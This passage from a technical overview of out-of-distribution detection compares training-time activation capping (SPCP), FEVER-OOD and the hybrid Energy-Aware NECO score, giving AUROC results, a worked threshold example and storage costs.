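ReAct caps the activation h_j, whereas SPCP caps the product of the activation and its weight. More importantly, SPCP applies the cap during training as well as afterwards. The network can no longer reach a high "airplane" logit through one or two dominant features, so it has to learn to use more features. The cap λ follows a running estimate of the largest terms and starts high so that it doesn't disturb early training.

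| ID data | Near-OOD AUROC, ordinary | Near-OOD AUROC, SPCP | Far-OOD AUROC, ordinary | Far-OOD AUROC, SPCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.58% | 91.57% | 91.21% | 94.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.91% | 81.25% | 79.77% | 82.17% |
| ImageNet-200 | 82.50% | 82.52% | 90.86% | 91.46% |

SPCP improves CIFAR-10 detection, which the edits to finished networks made worse. The gain shrinks as the number of classes grows and disappears on near-OOD images for ImageNet-200. Accuracy stayed within half a point of that from ordinary training on all three datasets.

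In an experiment on CIFAR-100, applying the cap only to a finished network raised far-OOD AUROC from 79.77% to 80.59% but lowered near-OOD AUROC from 80.91% to 79.50%. Applying it only during training raised far-OOD AUROC to 81.71% and near-OOD AUROC to 81.09%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the features the network learns under the cap. This fits the familiarity view, under which an OOD image with one familiar feature should have higher energy if the classifier requires many such features.

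Isaac-Medina and colleagues address a different weakness, which is that some changes in the features leave every logit the same. Their method, FEVER-OOD, uses a shorter feature vector to reduce the number of directions in which such changes can occur. It also adds a loss term that raises the smallest singular value of the weight matrix, so that other changes affect the logits more. On CIFAR-10, FEVER-OOD lowered FPR95 from 33.66% to 28.22%.

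The improvement is modest, and there is reason to expect a limit. Shortening the feature vector from 128 numbers to 20 reduces the null space for ten labels from 118 dimensions to 10, but the network must then encode all its information about an image in 20 numbers.

### Combining the energy with a feature score

A hybrid detector leaves the energy alone and adds a score that responds to features the logits miss. In *Energy-Aware NECO*, Zhang and colleagues apply this to every pixel of a road scene. They subtract the average ID feature vector μ from the pixel's feature vector and measure how much of the remainder lies along the main directions of ID variation:

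ratio = |P(h − μ)| / |h − μ|

P projects a vector onto those directions. A ratio near 1 means that the pixel's features vary in the usual ways, and a low ratio suggests an unknown object. The ratio and the energy have different scales, so Zhang and colleagues convert each to a number of standard deviations from its ID average, then add the two with weights of 0.6 for the ratio and 0.4 for the energy. They fit the averages and standard deviations on ID data alone.

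Suppose, for example, that the two scores are independent and normally distributed on ID data. A detector that uses one score and accepts 95% of ID pixels then flags any pixel whose score is more than 1.64 standard deviations from the mean towards the OOD side. For the weighted sum, the threshold is 1.19.

| Pixel | Ratio, deviations towards OOD | Energy, deviations towards OOD | Weighted sum | Result |
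|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat unusual by both scores | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Only the hybrid flags it |
| Unusual by energy alone | 0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | Only the energy flags it |

The hybrid can catch an unknown input that shows weakly in each of its scores, but it can miss one that shows strongly in only one score. On balance it helped in Zhang and colleagues' test. It also had a higher AUROC than an ensemble of several networks, 85.4% to 81.2%, and needed only one pass through one network. But the ensemble did better at thresholds strict enough to catch nearly all the unknown pixels, which may be the setting that matters most for a car. The test used one small set of road scenes, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other data.

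For whole images, the benefit depends on whether the unusual features lie outside the main ID directions. ViM, the hybrid that did well on medical images, did worse than energy alone on near-OOD images for ImageNet.

Hybrids also need more storage. A detector that uses only the minimum energy stores one number, its threshold. Energy-Aware NECO also stores the average feature vector, the main directions, and an average and a standard deviation for each of the two scores. For a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features, keeping 512 directions would take about a million numbers, or 4 megabytes at four bytes each. The Mahalanobis distance for 1,000 classes needs a mean for each class and a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, about 25 megabytes in total. A score that compares each input with the feature vectors of all 1.2 million ImageNet training images would need almost 10 gigabytes, unless it used only a sample of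 them.

The first two amounts are small compared with the network, which takes about 100 megabytes. The greater burden is getting access to the feature vectors and representative ID data, and recomputing these numbers whenever the network is retrained.
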